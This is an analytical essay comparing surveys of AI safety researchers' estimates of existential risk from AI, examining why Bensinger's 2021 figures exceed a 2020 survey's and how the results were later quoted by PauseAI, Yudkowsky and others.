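Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent the online survey described in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 (56%) replied. They mainly wanted to find out which kinds of AI catastrophe researchers considered most likely, but they also asked about the overall probability. One of the three posted the figures on overall probability below Bensinger's results.

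| | Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | Bensinger, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 75 of 135 | 44 of about 117 |
| Question | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | Question 2 |
| Way of answering | Choice from a list of percentages | Any number |
| Declared MIRI staff | 1 of 43 who named an employer | 5 of 27 who named an employer |
| Median | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 23% | 40% |

The difference is odd because the 2020 question was broader. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including deliberate misuse and wars that AI made worse. It also included disasters that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time, though the three researchers weren't sure respondents had realised this. When they asked respondents to divide the risk between scenarios, the median respondent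 gave only half of it to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems come to control the future. A 2020 figure for misalignment alone would presumably have been below 10%, so the gap with Question 2 would be even wider.

MIRI's larger share of the respondents is the most obvious explanation, but it explains little of the difference in medians. People who named an organisation other than MIRI still had a median of 26% on Question 2. It explains more of the difference in means, since the same group had a mean of 28%, only five points above the 2020 figure. But that comparison also excludes the 16 people who gave single numbers and no affiliation. Their mean was about 45%, and only some of them are likely to have worked at MIRI.

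Both surveys went to MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, but Bensinger also included DeepMind, OpenAI and people who had recently left OpenAI, while Clarke and colleagues included eight other organisations and some independent researchers. Bensinger thought their list had fewer AI researchers and more groups focused mainly on something other than AGI. According to the instructions, Clarke and colleagues' 2020 survey was for people who had taken the time to form their own views on the risk, while Bensinger's was for anyone who researched long-term AI topics. He guessed that his survey drew more alignment researchers who had never tried to forecast the risk, and that theirs drew more people who had forecast it carefully but mainly worked on other topics, such as biosecurity.

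This is plausible, since technical researchers in Bensinger's survey gave higher answers than strategy researchers. It can't be because he included OpenAI, though. The six people who named OpenAI averaged about 21% on Question 2, which lowered his overall mean.

Bensinger also suspected that the list of percentages in the 2020 survey may have lowered the answers. It had 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could suggest to respondents that a low answer was normal. The low options also came first, though he doubted that this mattered much. There is some evidence against the idea. Clarke and colleagues also asked about a world in which people from the effective altruist, longtermist and rationalist communities do no further work on AI safety and governance, and the median answer was 25% and the mean 32%. If respondents chose from the same list, they still gave high answers when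 they thought the situation called for them.

The wording may also have affected the answers. The member of the 2020 team who posted the figures thought that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", even though the two phrases were supposed to mean much the same. Some 2020 respondents might also have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, despite the definition they were given.

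A much larger survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), shows that wording can have an effect of this kind. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gave different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups of AI researchers. One version was about future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another was about humans being unable to control advanced AI systems and this causing the same outcome. The median answer was 5% for the first version and 10% for the second, even though the second event is one way for the first to happen and so can't be more likely.

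Bensinger also suggested that respondents who had followed his argument with Carlsmith might have anchored their estimates on the numbers in it, or wanted to please a survey-writer who worked at MIRI and was known to think the risk was high. Nobody can check this with the published data, because he didn't ask respondents whether they had read the thread. It isn't clear which way anchoring would have moved the estimates, since the thread contained Carlsmith's 5% as well as Bensinger's much higher numbers. Aird wouldn't have predicted an effect large enough to explain the gap.

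Aird and the 2020 team both came to favour a mixture of causes, including chance. That seems right. Some numbers support both the mix of respondents and the wording as causes, but the influence of Bensinger's own opinions remains a guess.

### Do worried people join the field?

These explanations all concern differences between groups of safety researchers. Carlsmith had mentioned a more general problem, a selection effect, before the survey existed. If worried people are the ones who join the field, a survey of it would find high estimates even if the evidence for those estimates were weak.

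The opposite argument is that the researchers' estimates are higher because they know more. If the case for worrying is good, people who study it closely will tend to become worried, and some of them will change careers as a result. Those who took the problem seriously years before it was fashionable may also have better judgement about it. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that the least concerned participants were also the least familiar with basic concepts in AI safety, which fits this argument to some extent. But people who find a subject unconvincing also tend not to read much about it, so the result fits the first argument nearly as well.

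Evidence on how people's opinions change after they join the field would help, and the 2020 survey has a little. Since their first year, 69% of its respondents had lowered their probability for the best-known scenario, in which a single hostile AI system rapidly becomes able to take over the world. So they hadn't simply held on to whatever had first alarmed them. But their overall estimates may not have fallen, because Clarke and colleagues thought that many of them might just have come to expect a different disaster to happen first.

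Bensinger noticed that people with high estimates were more likely to leave substantive comments, and he didn't know why. If they were more eager to explain their views, they may also have been more likely to respond at all, which would have skewed the sample toward high estimates. Anyone who judges the field by the quoted comments will also get a gloomier impression than they would from the numbers.

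Aird expected the respondents to know far more about the subject than he did, but he still gave an answer well below the one he predicted for them. He gave some weight to the views of people outside the field and thought that MIRI would be over-represented in the survey. He admitted that this felt "a bit weird".

### Shah's warning and the survey's later use

Two weeks after the results came out, Rohin Shah summarised them in the *Alignment Newsletter*. He called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and thought readers probably shouldn't conclude much from them about the actual level of risk. He asked readers not to link to the survey with the quote "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI". The same issue covered the 2020 survey, whose respondents disagreed a lot about which scenarios were likely. Shah saw that disagreement as another reason not to take Bensinger's results too seriously.

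Shah had helped to shape the survey and was hardly hostile to it. Each part of the quote he imagined leaves something out. The 30% is the median answer to one of two questions. Little more than a third of the people invited responded, and several of them gave a different number when they read the question more narrowly. "Doom" suggests extinction, which Bensinger had deliberately avoided asking about.

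People kept linking to the survey. LessWrong lists more than 40 pages, up to August 2025, that link to *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, many of them individual comments. Nine date from April 2022, just after a post announced a new and very bleak MIRI strategy under the heading "Death With Dignity". Readers were asking whether humanity was really that doomed, and the survey was one of the few places they could find out what a range of researchers thought.

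PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, uses the survey in two places. Its *polls and surveys* page repeats Shah's summary of the results almost word for word, including his remark about the "huge variation" in the answers and his rounding of the extremes to about 1% and 99% (the true figures are 1.9% and 98%). The page leaves out his warning and doesn't give the number of people who replied.

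PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* leaves out more detail. It ranks public figures by their p(doom), an informal term for someone's probability that AI causes a catastrophe, alongside comparisons such as Russian roulette and the yearly risk of a shark attack. Bensinger's respondents appear as a single entry, between the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, with the note "Mean from 44 AI safety researchers in 2021". Bensinger asked two questions, whose means were ten points apart, and the note doesn't identify which mean is listed. Both means came from fewer than 44 people, since one respondent gave only ranges. Using the mean also makes the field look more worried than the median would. PauseAI does tell readers that people define p(doom) differently and often leave out the time horizon.

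The most widely read piece to link to the survey was probably a March 2023 TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. He called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large AI training runs and wrote that many researchers "steeped in these issues" expect that building superhumanly smart AI, under anything like current circumstances, would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

The survey only partly supports this. Question 2 included outcomes in which people survive, which would tend to make answers higher than for Yudkowsky's claim, but it didn't assume that anyone builds superhuman AI, which would tend to make them lower. As a rough stand-in for his claim, the question supports "many researchers" but not "most". Of the 43 people, 18 gave 50% or more, and at least four of those gave exactly 50%, so at most 14, or about a third, considered a catastrophe more likely than not.

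Yudkowsky dislikes the habit of trading such numbers. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, reproduces his objections. Among other things, he wants estimates to be conditional on what people do about the problem, and he points out that people with the same number may have completely different expectations of how things will go. He would rather ask what minimum policy someone thinks would prevent extinction.

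Bensinger's survey is less open to the first objection than most p(doom) figures, because Question 1 compares the expected future with one in which humanity makes an enormous research effort. The second objection applies fully. Three people all answered 50% to Question 2, and only their comments show that one was thinking of the importance of work on deployment, another of the incoherence of human preferences, and the third of the chance that nobody ever builds advanced AI.

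When a reader asked in 2021 whether he or MIRI planned more surveys, Bensinger described that year's survey as a one-off. In 2023, though, he made a chart for recording people's current views, with many more questions than the two he had started with. The 2025 post welcomed the attempt at nuance but called the chart too complicated for regular use, because most people will tolerate only a couple of short questions. It suggested separating the risk of building superintelligence soon, with present techniques and under present conditions, from the overall risk. One commenter objected that this would cause a different confusion, because people would quote the answer about present techniques as a prediction of what will happen, when future developers may well use different ones.

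Another critic, commenting on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023), which links to Bensinger's results, doubted that such survey answers measure anything. The critic argued that most machine-learning researchers have no state of mind that a probability of AI catastrophe would describe, so any number they give when asked isn't really "theirs". This argument is less convincing for safety researchers, who think about the subject for a living, though about a dozen of Bensinger's respondents had warned that their numbers were rough or unstable.

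### Later surveys

The October 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues is far larger than Bensinger's, with 2,778 respondents who had recently published at leading AI venues. Most answered one of three questions about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Depending on the question, the median was 5% or 10%, and between 41% and 51% of those asked put the chance at 10% or more. The respondents build and study AI in general, and the questions described a worse outcome than "drastically less" future value, so the lower medians don't show that concern fell after 2021.

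In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven complained that the questions in AI Impacts' large survey left it unclear what the imagined AI could do and when it would arrive. He thought such vague ideas distracted from more urgent problems. The article also noted that AI Impacts had received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that it was worth having at least one survey on whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She later wrote for AI Impacts that people had underestimated how robust the method was, perhaps partly because the group had described it too briefly. Van Erven's complaint about vagueness would apply at least as well to Bensinger's questions, which didn't specify the timing or size of the loss.

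Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. They also cite a 2022 study in which 15 specialists in existential risk gave a median of 4.75% for AI causing human extinction by 2100, while 88 people with strong forecasting records gave 0.38%. Both figures cover only extinction, and only until 2100, so neither contradicts Bensinger's medians.

The respondents to the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders were closer to the group Bensinger wanted to reach. Their median answer of 25% falls between his survey's medians of 20% and 30%, but this doesn't show that opinion in the field stayed the same, because the respondents and questions were different.
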